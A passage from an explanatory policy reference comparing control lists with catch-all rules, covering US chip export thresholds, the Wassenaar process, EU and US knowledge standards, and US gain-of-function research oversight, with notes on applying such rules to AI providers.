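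| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Link to other chips (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 2.9 |
| On the list under the October 2022 entry | Yes | No | No |
| On the list under the October 2023 entry | Yes | Yes | No |

News of the H20 came out in November 2023, about three weeks after the revision. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. This restored interconnect speed as a criterion 18 months after the bureau had dropped it. Only three months later, in July 2025, NVIDIA said the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

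President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in return for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold for the strictest tier. The bureau put this into effect in January 2026 by changing its policy on licence applications while keeping the chip on the list. Officials would now consider applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips that scored under 21,000 and had memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers had to meet conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on the volume shipped to China. Officials now used one set of thresholds to decide whether a seller needed a licence and another to decide how to treat the application.

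### How fast the lines aged

NVIDIA's first workaround became public about a month after the original rule. The government revised the rule eleven months later and applied it to NVIDIA's datacentre chips on 23 October 2023, ahead of the general start date in November. The H20, a later chip, needed no export licence for about 17 months after it was first reported. In both cases NVIDIA adapted within weeks, but officials took most of a year or longer to establish that the new chip mattered, agree on a better measure and write it into the rules.

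Buyers used gaps in the controls. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. An earlier DeepSeek model reportedly used A100s that the company had stockpiled before October 2022. The bureau later explained that it published the 2022 rule before inviting comments because a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. As a result, exporters discovered the confusing phrase about items "elsewhere" on the list only after the rule had legal force.

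A fixed threshold also becomes too broad as ordinary products improve. Datacentre chips have roughly doubled their 16-bit performance every year and a half, and gaming chips have improved too. The bureau excluded non-datacentre chips partly to keep the entry from covering more and more of them. But the exclusion applies only below a score of 4,800, so that number will need updating too.

Thresholds in a list for AI agents would encourage the same behaviour. If a company forbade scans of more than ten unregistered network addresses, a user could scan ten, open another session and scan ten more. Lowering the limit to five would slow this down but not make it much harder. The density test worked better because it measured something that splitting the product did not change, at least down to the floor of 1,600.

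### A threshold for AI models

In January 2025 the bureau applied the same technique to AI models. According to Allen and Goldston, its AI Diffusion Framework created the first US entry for model weights, 4E091. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, roughly what 10,000 A100s could perform in a year at full speed. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

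The number of training operations is a less convenient measure than a chip's processing score. An outsider can't look it up in a brochure and can only estimate it, so an official would have to rely on the developer's records. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because a growing number of ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper, and capable models fall below it as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. If a method halves the computation needed, for example, a developer can match an older model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations with one that takes 0.6 × 10^26, and the entry covers only the older one.

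The drafters had partly foreseen this. They also exempted unpublished models that were less capable than the best published ones, so the entry would have narrowed without amendment as published models improved. Extending it to efficient models below the threshold, however, would have required an amendment.

Nobody found out how well this would work, because in May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, doubts that most controls on AI software would be effective and argues that any new ones should be narrow. The 2018 export control statute directs officials to weigh whether foreign countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad.

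### How a Wassenaar entry changes

One government wrote all of these rules and could change them when it liked. Most entries on national lists come from international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where every member has to agree. A member that wants a change usually submits a proposal by early March, on a form that sets out the existing text, the new text and a technical justification. The member is also asked whether countries outside the group already sell the item, whether states can control it in practice and whether another group lists it. Experts negotiate until the autumn, and a plenary meeting formally decides in December. Governments then amend their own laws, which some do immediately and others take almost a year to do.

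According to Evans, there are usually about 60 proposals a year. Some succeed quickly, while others take several years. Under an unwritten rule, if a proposal has failed for three years, its sponsor must withdraw it and reformulate it before submitting it again. Even proposals with technical merit can fail, because several states have vetoed every change in a given year to make an unrelated political point.

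Under this timetable, a member that read about the A800 in November 2022 could have submitted new wording by March 2023 and, if nobody objected, won approval in December. The change would have reached exporters between then and late 2024. The American fix of October 2023 therefore came only two months before the earliest possible Wassenaar change, though more than a year before the latest. The larger advantage of acting alone was that no other country could block the change. Negotiating new wording for the intrusion software entry took two years, even though the entry's critics and many officials wanted it.

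The members had already had this problem with computers. During the 1990s a new performance limit took around two years to get from proposal to national law. Computers roughly doubled in speed in that time, so negotiators had to guess where the market would be when the limit took effect. Then people learned to link ordinary machines into a supercomputer, which made a limit on single machines mostly ineffective. Evans concludes that a definition should stay usable for at least as long as the members need to change it. The interconnect condition of 2022 would have failed that test badly as an international entry, and it did poorly even as a national one. An AI company can rewrite its usage policy in days, so it can use narrower and more technical entries than a treaty group can, provided that it updates them as needed instead of waiting for an annual review.

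Removing an entry requires the same consensus as adding one. Companies often start the removal process because a rule restricts them while foreign competitors sell freely. The sponsoring government then argues that the item no longer meets the criteria for listing. Wassenaar has no general sunset clause, which would make entries expire unless members renewed them. It occasionally gives a single item an end date through a "validity note", for example when members need new wording at once and have not had time to study its effects. In 2012 only three such notes were active.

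Without expiry dates, old entries tend to stay. The Nuclear Suppliers Group left one of its lists of nuclear equipment largely unchanged from the 1970s until it began a full review in 2010. Over three years, members considered about 120 proposals and approved 54, very few of which removed anything. They reasoned that officials could consider commercial interests when deciding on licences. That is reasonable in a trade with few buyers, although exporters must still apply for licences because of surplus entries. An AI company that answers millions of requests a day has no similar licensing stage where it can correct for an overly broad entry.

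### Deadlock and smaller groups

Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement became much harder to reach after Russia, a member, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia reportedly vetoed new categories for the control lists in 2023 (Bromley and Brockmann 2024, *A Tale of Two Systems*). Members still publish revised editions of the lists, most recently in December 2025, but the blockage affects the additions that governments most want when a technology is new.

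The United States said in 2022 that it would replace its chip entry with an international one if a suitable group adopted it. Instead, it sought out the few countries whose cooperation it needed. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Japan makes other essential equipment, so the United States reportedly reached an agreement with those two governments on chipmaking tools. Allen and Goldston consider the older international system too inflexible and slow for such controls.

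The European Union had a particular difficulty because its common list draws exclusively on the international ones and stops growing when they do. Member states can add national entries, and several did so in 2023 and 2024 for technologies such as quantum computers. Since 2021, a member state has also been able to require a licence on the basis of another's national entry. This lets a new entry spread without unanimous agreement, but each government decides whether to apply it, so an exporter in one member state may need a licence for a product that a competitor in another can ship without one.

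## Catch-all export controls: reaching what is not on the list

NVIDIA could design a chip to fall just outside an entry on the control list because the entry described the chip. A catch-all rule depends mainly on what the buyer will do with the product, so redesigning the product doesn't help. But exporters then have to judge their customers, often on very little evidence.

### Why governments added catch-all rules

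Chemical weapons plants and fertiliser factories both need pumps, valves and steel tanks. A control list can include the most specialised models, but listing every pump would hold up much ordinary trade. During the 1980s Iraq bought much of the equipment for its weapons programmes from Western companies, including industrial goods that were on no list. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which led to the American catch-all rules. In an analysis for CSET, Weinstein and Wolf explain that the government aimed these rules at widely available goods that are still useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

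### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps its catch-all rules in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, and some of them depend on how an item will be used. *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item under American jurisdiction if the exporter knows that somebody will use the item to develop, make or stockpile such weapons anywhere in the world. No licence exceptions apply, and officials refuse the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapons. Similar sections cover nuclear weapons and missiles.

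Other sections depend on the user, relying on the Entity List, where the United States put four spyware companies in 2023, and on a separate list of military end users. According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee that runs the Entity List can add an organisation by majority vote if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to think the organisation threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Removing one is harder because it takes a unanimous vote.

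Section 744.6 restricts the activities of "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. They may not "support" certain weapons programmes or military intelligence services without a licence, even if no American product is involved. According to the August 2026 text in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, support includes any contract, service or employment that "you know may assist or benefit" the forbidden use. The BIS wording in force in 2003 covered only services that a person knew "will directly assist" weapons work. The work of an accountant for a company that supplies a weapons plant may well benefit the plant, though it hardly assists it directly.

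Wording this broad needs exceptions. In October 2022 BIS used the section to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip factories in China. The current text exempts clerical work, such as arranging a shipment, and most individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries. BIS (2024) proposed a revised definition of "support" in July 2024 because members of the public had asked what the term meant. The proposal was still under review in September 2025.

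### What counts as knowing

An exporter knows about a forbidden use if the buyer admits it. The American definition of knowledge also includes "awareness of a high probability", which officials can infer from evidence that the exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, describes this as a standard against wilful blindness. The standard has been part of American anti-bribery law since 1988 and of the export rules since 1996.

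The rule doesn't put a number on "high probability." In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and asking what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would conclude. BIS argued that this would change little in practice, but the most common view among the 18 commenters was that it would change the substance of the rule. Those commenters had a point, because a careless seller who misses an obvious warning isn't aware of a high probability, even though a reasonable person would have been. BIS withdrew the proposal in October 2006.

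In most cases the buyer doesn't admit to a forbidden use, so exporters rely on "red flags", circumstances that should make them suspicious. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Other red flags include a buyer who declines routine installation and a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter who sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer says without checking it, but one who sees any must inquire. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, because going ahead risks a finding that it had knowledge.

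BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind." A company may not tell its sales staff to keep customers from discussing what a product is for. Officials usually treat such a policy as making a violation worse, and they can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company.

The guidance listed 12 red flags in 2004 and now lists 29, although the last is suspended. Many of the newer ones concern particular situations in the chip industry, such as a factory connected by a bridge or tunnel to another building that makes advanced chips. Although the catch-all rules don't need a list of products, officials now have to keep a list of suspicious circumstances up to date.

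The government can also remove doubt by telling an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. For chemical and biological weapons, officials need only find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to a forbidden use, which is a lower standard than the exporter knowledge that otherwise triggers the requirement. They can give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days. The letters that NVIDIA received in August 2022 and April 2025 were notices of this general kind. A letter is clear and quick, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other companies must still follow the general rule.

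### The European rules: awareness and suspicion

Article 4 of the European Union's Regulation 2021/821 gives the authorities a larger part in the decision. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item is or may be intended for any of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them
- a military use in a country under an arms embargo
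- parts for military goods that somebody exported illegally

An exporter who has not heard from the authorities but is "aware" of such a use must notify them, and they decide whether to require a licence. The regulation itself imposes no duty on an exporter who only has grounds for suspecting such a use, but it allows each member state to create one.

Article 5 applies a similar scheme to unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Whether an exporter must notify the authorities depends on what its own checks have found. The article partly closes the gap left by the narrow Wassenaar entry for internet-monitoring systems.

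Article 9 lets a member state adopt national control entries for reasons such as public security or human rights, and Bromley and Brockmann report that the Netherlands used it to control chipmaking equipment. Article 10 lets a second member state apply those entries if its authorities have told the exporter that the item may go to a use that threatens public security or human rights.

### A pump for a bottling plant

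A small manufacturer sells an acid-resistant pump that falls just short of the specifications on the control list. A trading company orders six, supposedly for a bottling plant. A much cheaper pump would work for bottling, the buyer doesn't want installation, and the delivery address belongs to a freight company. The table shows how each set of rules applies to the manufacturer, depending on what it has learned.

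| What the manufacturer has | United States | EU state with the basic duty only | EU state that has added suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order with nothing odd about it | Can ship | Can ship | Can ship |
| The implausible order described above | Must inquire, and risks a violation if it ships without a good answer | Can probably ship | Needs a licence |
| An e-mail showing that the pumps are for a chemical weapons plant | Needs a licence | Must notify the authorities, who decide | Must notify the authorities, who decide |
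| A letter from the authorities requiring a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

The European and American rules differ most when an order is implausible. Under the basic European duty, the manufacturer can argue that an odd order did not make it aware of anything, whereas an American manufacturer has to ask the buyer about it. If the buyer replies that the plant cleans its pipes with acid, that explains the choice of pump but not the delivery to a freight company, so the manufacturer should also ask where the freight company will send the goods.

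Under the American definition, a new employee who processed the order without noticing anything odd may not have had knowledge. The employee probably would have had knowledge under the reasonable-person test that BIS withdrew in 2006.

### How well the rules work

Bromley and Brockmann note that EU governments interpret and apply parts of the regulation differently. Each government investigates and prosecutes violations itself, and many have little experience doing so. One government might therefore stop an order that another would let through. In 2021 the EU created a group for officials to share information on enforcement. The United States prosecutes far more often, and in early 2023 it announced 25 additional prosecutors for sanctions and export control cases.

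There is little direct evidence on over-compliance, meaning lawful sales that companies abandon out of caution. However, in defending its 2004 proposal, BIS claimed that the exact definition of knowledge would rarely matter, because an exporter with any reason to suspect a forbidden use would either apply for a licence or give up the sale. If BIS was right, many exporters already behave as if suspicion were the legal test. The real bottling plants that lose their pumps as a result don't appear in licensing statistics, because nobody applies for a licence for an abandoned sale.

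Small companies probably bear much of the burden. In 2003, 149 businesses applied for licences that depended on their knowledge of a use or user. BIS estimated that up to 106 were small, counting every company it could not identify as large. BIS expected the proposal to add little cost, citing its free telephone advice and training courses that cost $75 to $350. This estimate left out the cost of lost sales and of staff time spent investigating customers.

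A recent prosecution provides an example of strong evidence of knowledge. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, it had supplied China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since February 2015, through a customer called Central South CAD Center. A few months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters and to use Central South CAD Center's name in English. Employees in China also hid the real customer from the company's compliance staff, but that did not protect the company. The case would have been harder to prove if staff had had the same suspicions but never written them down.

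### Companies owned by listed companies

A rule that names users has a similar weakness to a rule that names products, because a listed company can set up a new company under a different name. The American Entity List used to cover a listed company's branches in the same country but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. BIS kept adding subsidiaries one by one, and listed companies could create more.

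In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which automatically restricted any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule added their stakes together, so it covered a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another. It also followed chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the rule restricted the third as well, although the listed company's indirect stake in it was only 25%.

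This made it harder to escape the list by taking a new name, but it also made compliance much more difficult. Exporters had previously been able to search a government database for a customer's name. BIS acknowledged in the Federal Register that the database would no longer be complete. Exporters now had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could hold them liable even for an honest mistake. If an exporter knew that a customer had a listed owner but not how large the owner's stake was, it had to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception.

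BIS chose 50% partly because the Treasury Department already used that figure for financial sanctions, so many companies had some practice checking it. A listed firm could still reduce its stake to 49%, much as NVIDIA reduced the A800's link speed. To discourage this, BIS made a significant minority stake a red flag and kept its power to list such companies individually.

The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it on 10 November 2025, and a year later BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treated the extension as part of the US-China trade truce, so the delay is weak evidence about whether the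 rule was well designed.

BIS estimated that a one-year suspension would save 245 licence applications. This figure leaves out most of the work, because an exporter might check the owners of a thousand customers and find only one for which it needs a licence.

### Help from an AI model

When GPT-4 was still new, Weinstein and Wolf argued that the catch-all rules already apply to much of the help that people could get from large language models. An American model is software, so anyone who exports it knowing that the recipient will use it to develop a missile needs a licence, whether or not the model is on a list. BIS can also tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk.

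Section 744.6 goes further because it covers services. An American who uses a model to help develop a biological weapon violates it even if the model is foreign or anyone can download it. Weinstein and Wolf also contend that the section avoids the free-speech objections to banning publication, because it restricts what people do with information rather than its release. By the same reasoning, the section could apply to an AI company as well as to its customer, because "US persons" include companies and answering a customer's questions is a service. The company would violate the section if it knew that its answers might benefit a weapons programme.

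Weinstein and Wolf also identify large gaps. The rules don't apply if nobody knows about the weapons use and BIS has sent no notice. They don't cover foreigners abroad who use foreign products outside American jurisdiction. They also don't cover activities entirely within the United States that involve no foreigners, so a list of forbidden uses for AI agents could not rely on export law alone.

Brockmann (2026), writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is more cautious about how well export controls can work for AI. Control lists generally exempt software and information in the public domain, which includes many AI models. The American restrictions on supporting weapons programmes have no such exemption, but officials can enforce them only if they find out about the support. AI models usually cross borders as data, which officials can't inspect at a port. To prove a violation,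 they may need a specialised audit of a company's computers. Some researchers and companies don't realise they are exporters.

According to SIPRI, treaties give clear guidance on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but states have not agreed which military uses of AI are too dangerous to support. A catch-all clause can cover unforeseen ways of reaching a forbidden result only if its drafters have decided what that result is. Brockmann suggests that governments name specific uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers.

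In November 2026 BIS extended its chip controls to cover remote access as well as physical shipments. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) wanted to stop customers from avoiding the controls by renting chips in a third country. A data centre can check where a customer is headquartered more easily than what it intends to compute, although the meaning of "significant" is open to dispute.

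### What an AI provider would have to know

A pump manufacturer sees a few e-mails and an order form, but an AI company may hold the complete record of an agent's work. If holding a record counted as knowing its contents, the company would know about every harmful task its agents performed. But employees never read most of these records, and BIS wrote its guidance with human sales staff in mind. If an employee does read a chat about building a chemical weapon, the company is in much the same position as a manufacturer that receives an incriminating e-mail.

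An automatic flag from a classifier is harder to categorize. In the worked example at the start of this reference, most of the narrow entry's stops were correct, but fewer than 1 in 100 of the broad entry's were. A flag from the narrow entry could reasonably count as awareness of a high probability, while one from the broad entry would be closer to a red flag, which creates a duty to inquire. The broad entry produced 10,090 stops a month. At ten minutes each, the inquiries would take nearly 1,700 hours a month, or the work of about ten full-time employees.

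A company that can be held liable for what it learns from monitoring has a reason to monitor less. The rule against self-blinding is meant to remove that incentive. It applies clearly to a company that switches off a working classifier because the results are inconvenient, but less clearly to one that never built the classifier or that promised customers, for privacy reasons, not to keep their chats. A catch-all clause for AI agents should therefore specify what monitoring the company must do, because a knowledge standard alone exposes the most careful companies to the most liability.

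The abandoned 2004 proposal offered a possible remedy by protecting exporters from liability if they investigated red flags, reported them to BIS before shipping and got BIS to agree that the red flags had been resolved. Commenters called the procedure too complex, and several predicted that few companies would use it. BIS expected to take up to 45 days to handle most reports. That is far too slow for an agent's task, but an AI company could pause a suspicious account while it waited.

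The same proposal would have expected a maker of specially ordered equipment to inquire more thoroughly than a distributor of standard goods. By that reasoning, a company that builds a custom agent for a chemical laboratory should ask more questions than one that sells cheap subscriptions to the public.

The strictest of these export rules concern weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, so governments can justify losing some lawful trade to vague wording. The same wording would be much harder to justify for spam or minor fraud, where a cautious company might turn away thousands of honest customers to prevent small losses. It would be easier to adapt the practice of governments notifying companies about specific customers. If officials told an AI company that an account belonged to a weapons programme, the company could close it within minutes, but the customer could open another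 under a different name.

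## US oversight of dangerous biology research: from a list of agents to a test of consequences

Export officials keep a long list and add a catch-all clause, but the United States has handled dangerous biology research differently. In 2004 its scientific advisers proposed a list of worrying kinds of experiments. The government later limited its oversight to experiments on 15 named pathogens and toxins, and then lengthened that list. In July 2026 it dropped the list and banned federal funding for any research that fits a broad description of its effects and possible consequences.

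The disputed experiments alter a virus to learn which changes make it spread more easily. Scientists can then watch for those changes in nature and help others prepare a vaccine. But the same knowledge could help an attacker, and the altered virus could escape from the laboratory. People often call this work "gain-of-function" research, although the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that the term also covers much research that is not high-risk.

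### The experiments of concern, 2004

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, proposed the first of these lists in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more virulent, help it spread, change the range of species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

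The committee had good reason to name effects rather than pathogens. A few years earlier, Australian researchers working on pest control had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so nobody would have put it on a list of dangerous pathogens. But it is related to smallpox, and the finding alarmed biosecurity experts.

A list of effects covers a lot of harmless work. In many ordinary studies, scientists make microbes resistant to drugs, often to learn how a treatment might fail. The committee could tolerate this breadth because the listed experiments only had to be reviewed, and none were forbidden. The government created the advisory board the committee had suggested, but took eight years to turn the seven categories into a binding rule.

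### The 2012 policy: two keys

In late 2011 two research teams tried to publish studies in which they had made bird flu spread between mammals. A few months later, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) set up regular reviews of research that federal agencies funded or carried out.

A project came under the policy only if it passed two tests. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents, including anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and botulinum toxin, and it had to be a type of experiment likely to produce one of seven effects. The University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background* explains that the agents and the experiment types define dual-use research of concern (DURC) only "when combined". The seven effects resembled the National Academies' list, but the drafters dropped the entry on weapons and added entries on making a population more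 susceptible to disease and on recreating extinct agents.

A project that passed both tests counted as DURC only if reviewers also judged that someone could directly misapply its results and so threaten public health, agriculture or national security on a broad scale. The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* from ASPR, the federal health department's office for emergency preparedness, gives the full definition.

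The list of agents made the policy easy to apply. An administrator who knew little virology could clear most of a university's research by checking it for 15 names, leaving only a few projects for experts to consider. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the government had checked a few hundred projects on the listed agents and found that a handful met the criteria. If so few projects on the most feared pathogens raised serious concerns, the share across all of biology must be much smaller.

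But a rule with two conditions does not cover a project that fails either one, much as the 2022 export rule did not cover NVIDIA's A800 chip. Researchers often choose a milder relative of a dangerous pathogen for safety, and this choice also took the project outside the policy, whatever the results might reveal about the dangerous one. ASPR acknowledged that research outside the policy could also be DURC. Universities could choose to review such work, but the federal government did not oversee those reviews.

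The government was also slow to update the policy. A stated purpose of the policy was to collect information for a revised version, yet the 15 names on its list stayed the same for more than a decade and included no coronavirus when the pandemic began in 2020. Extending the duties to universities also took years. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on the extension in February 2013, according to its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). It issued the final version in September 2014, and universities had another year to comply.

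### The 2024 policy: a longer list and two categories

In May 2024 the White House tried to fix these problems with the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* explains that a Category 1 project still had to involve both a listed agent and an outcome such as increased transmissibility. But the policy greatly lengthened the list of agents to include all "select agents", which laboratories may hold only if they register with the government, and many other pathogens that require high-containment laboratories. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members to expect to have to evaluate substantially more projects.

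Category 2 defined pathogens by their likely effects instead of listing them by name. It covered any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, and any that researchers could reasonably expect to turn into one. The relevant outcomes were greater transmissibility in humans, greater virulence in humans, and better evasion of human immunity. UConn's *IRE Overview* adds generating or using an eradicated or extinct pathogen of this kind as a fourth. The standard for the most dangerous research was therefore vaguer than the fairly precise rule universities had for most research, but it could cover a pathogen that did not yet exist.

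The drafters also described types of research that would typically fall outside Category 2, which gave worried researchers something definite to rely on. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the older guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The policy was also narrower than a version the government had proposed a year earlier, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

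Nobody found out how well the 2024 policy would have worked. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. Accounts differ on whether it ever applied. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the administration had suspended it in January. *Dual Use Research of Concern Policy and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025), from the University of Utah's biosafety committee, treats it as in force from 6 May. The policy's published start date supports the university's account, but by then researchers already knew that the policy was due to be revised or replaced.

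The order also required agencies to suspend federally funded research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work, which it defined by its effects rather than by a list of pathogens. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, said it would not consider new awards for such work. According to press reports, NIH suspended dozens of existing projects that summer, many of them on tuberculosis. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts had called the order vague and overly broad in its wording, while Lipsitch cautiously supported it. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology led many other scientific organisations in writing to officials about how they were carrying out the order.

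### The wording of July 2026

Officials took more than 14 months to produce the replacement. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, describes its approach as a shift from list-based to risk-based. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by three elements: a biological agent, one of seven outcomes, and possible harm to society.

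The first element excludes very little. A biological agent is any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water (as bread mould does), or damage equipment or natural resources.

The research must also seek, achieve or carry a "substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity to it or a vaccine's protection against it
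- making it resist useful treatments or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

This is nearly the same list as in 2012, but it now applies to every pathogen instead of 15 agents. The drafters also removed an exception from the entry on immunity, which in 2012 left out work with a clinical or agricultural justification. Some entries are very broad when read literally. For example, an experiment that makes a virus unable to infect humans changes which species it infects, so it meets this part of the definition even though it makes the virus safer.

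The three verbs depend on different evidence. Reviewers can learn what a project seeks from the proposal, but they can't know what it achieves until the work is done. The executive order had used only those two verbs. By adding "substantial risk", the drafters covered a scientist who neither wants a dangerous result nor has yet produced one. This closes a gap, since the mousepox result was an accident, but it requires reviewers to predict an experiment's result before anyone knows it.

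The last element therefore has to exclude nearly all harmless work. It requires that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The consequences can also include an "information hazard", which the policy does not define but which usually means knowledge that would help someone do harm. The word "could" sets no minimum probability, so the test is as open to dispute as Diver's "unreasonable risk" rule for pilots.

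A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the potential benefit of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the harm. This is hard to reconcile with the policy's opening, which presents dangerous gain-of-function research as work that nobody should ever do. If the benefits count when reviewers decide whether research is dangerous, the ban is less absolute than the opening suggests; otherwise, the footnote has no effect.

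The policy is much blunter about foreign research. It bars federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", and for such research by listed institutions and individuals anywhere outside the United States. Life sciences research includes all study of living organisms, so a survey of wild birds in one of these countries would lose its funding just as work on a dangerous virus would. Officials must therefore still maintain a list, but of countries, institutions and individuals instead of pathogens, and they must publish it and review it at least once a year.

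### "Potential" research and the review body

The category below the banned one is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes and could have the same serious consequences. Agencies may fund it only after an independent third-party body has reviewed it and made a recommendation.

The two categories depend on how likely a bad outcome is. The policy treats an outcome as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. A "substantial risk" moves a project into the banned category, but the policy does not define the term. If experts think an experiment has a 15% chance of making a virus spread more easily, that is more than trivial, so the project belongs at least in the potential category, but the policy gives no way to tell whether it is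 banned.

The definition of a risk mitigation plan adds to the confusion. Researchers seeking funding for potential research must submit a plan that changes the experiment to ensure nothing dangerous happens. But under the definition, the plan is not a way to allow dangerous or potential research. Read literally, the definition would require researchers to redesign a project until it was no longer even potential research, although elsewhere the policy lets agencies fund potential research after review.

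The review body will include specialists in fields such as microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. It should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an expedited review for a declared emergency or a critical national security need. The funding agency makes the final decision. The body must also report publicly on its recommendations each year. These reports could gradually clarify the wording by letting researchers compare their projects with earlier ones, but only if they give reasons and describe the research in enough detail. The body may withhold sensitive information, which could limit that detail.

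### Attestations, audits and penalties

The review body sees only proposals that someone has flagged, so the system depends on researchers judging their own work. Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the project is dangerous or potential gain-of-function research and attest to this in writing. The university must certify the application, and the funding agency then checks the proposals it is considering funding. If the researcher thinks the project may qualify, they must also prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits with a university committee of at least five members.

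Researchers have an incentive to answer no, because a yes brings more paperwork, a long wait and possibly a refusal. To counter this, the review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. The policy sets no minimum, so the body could lawfully audit none. Even at the full 25% rate, a researcher who made one false attestation a year would have a 42% chance (0.75³) of avoiding an audit for three years. If agencies collected 20,000 negative attestations in a year, auditing 25% of them would mean reading 5,000 files.

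For a false attestation, a researcher can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Under the policy, officials can treat a researcher's violation as the institution's too, and agencies must state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses and private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf.

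Researchers can also lose funding for failing to recognise dangerous research that they did not anticipate, even if they honestly missed a warning sign. American export rules, by contrast, generally require some awareness of a forbidden use. Once researchers realise that a project may meet the banned definition, they must stop immediately and notify officials within 24 hours. A cautious researcher would therefore flag everything doubtful or avoid the subject.

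The duties extend beyond federally funded projects. A university that receives federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects that somebody else pays for. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures, although refusing may affect its chances of future funding. The drafters acknowledge that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation.

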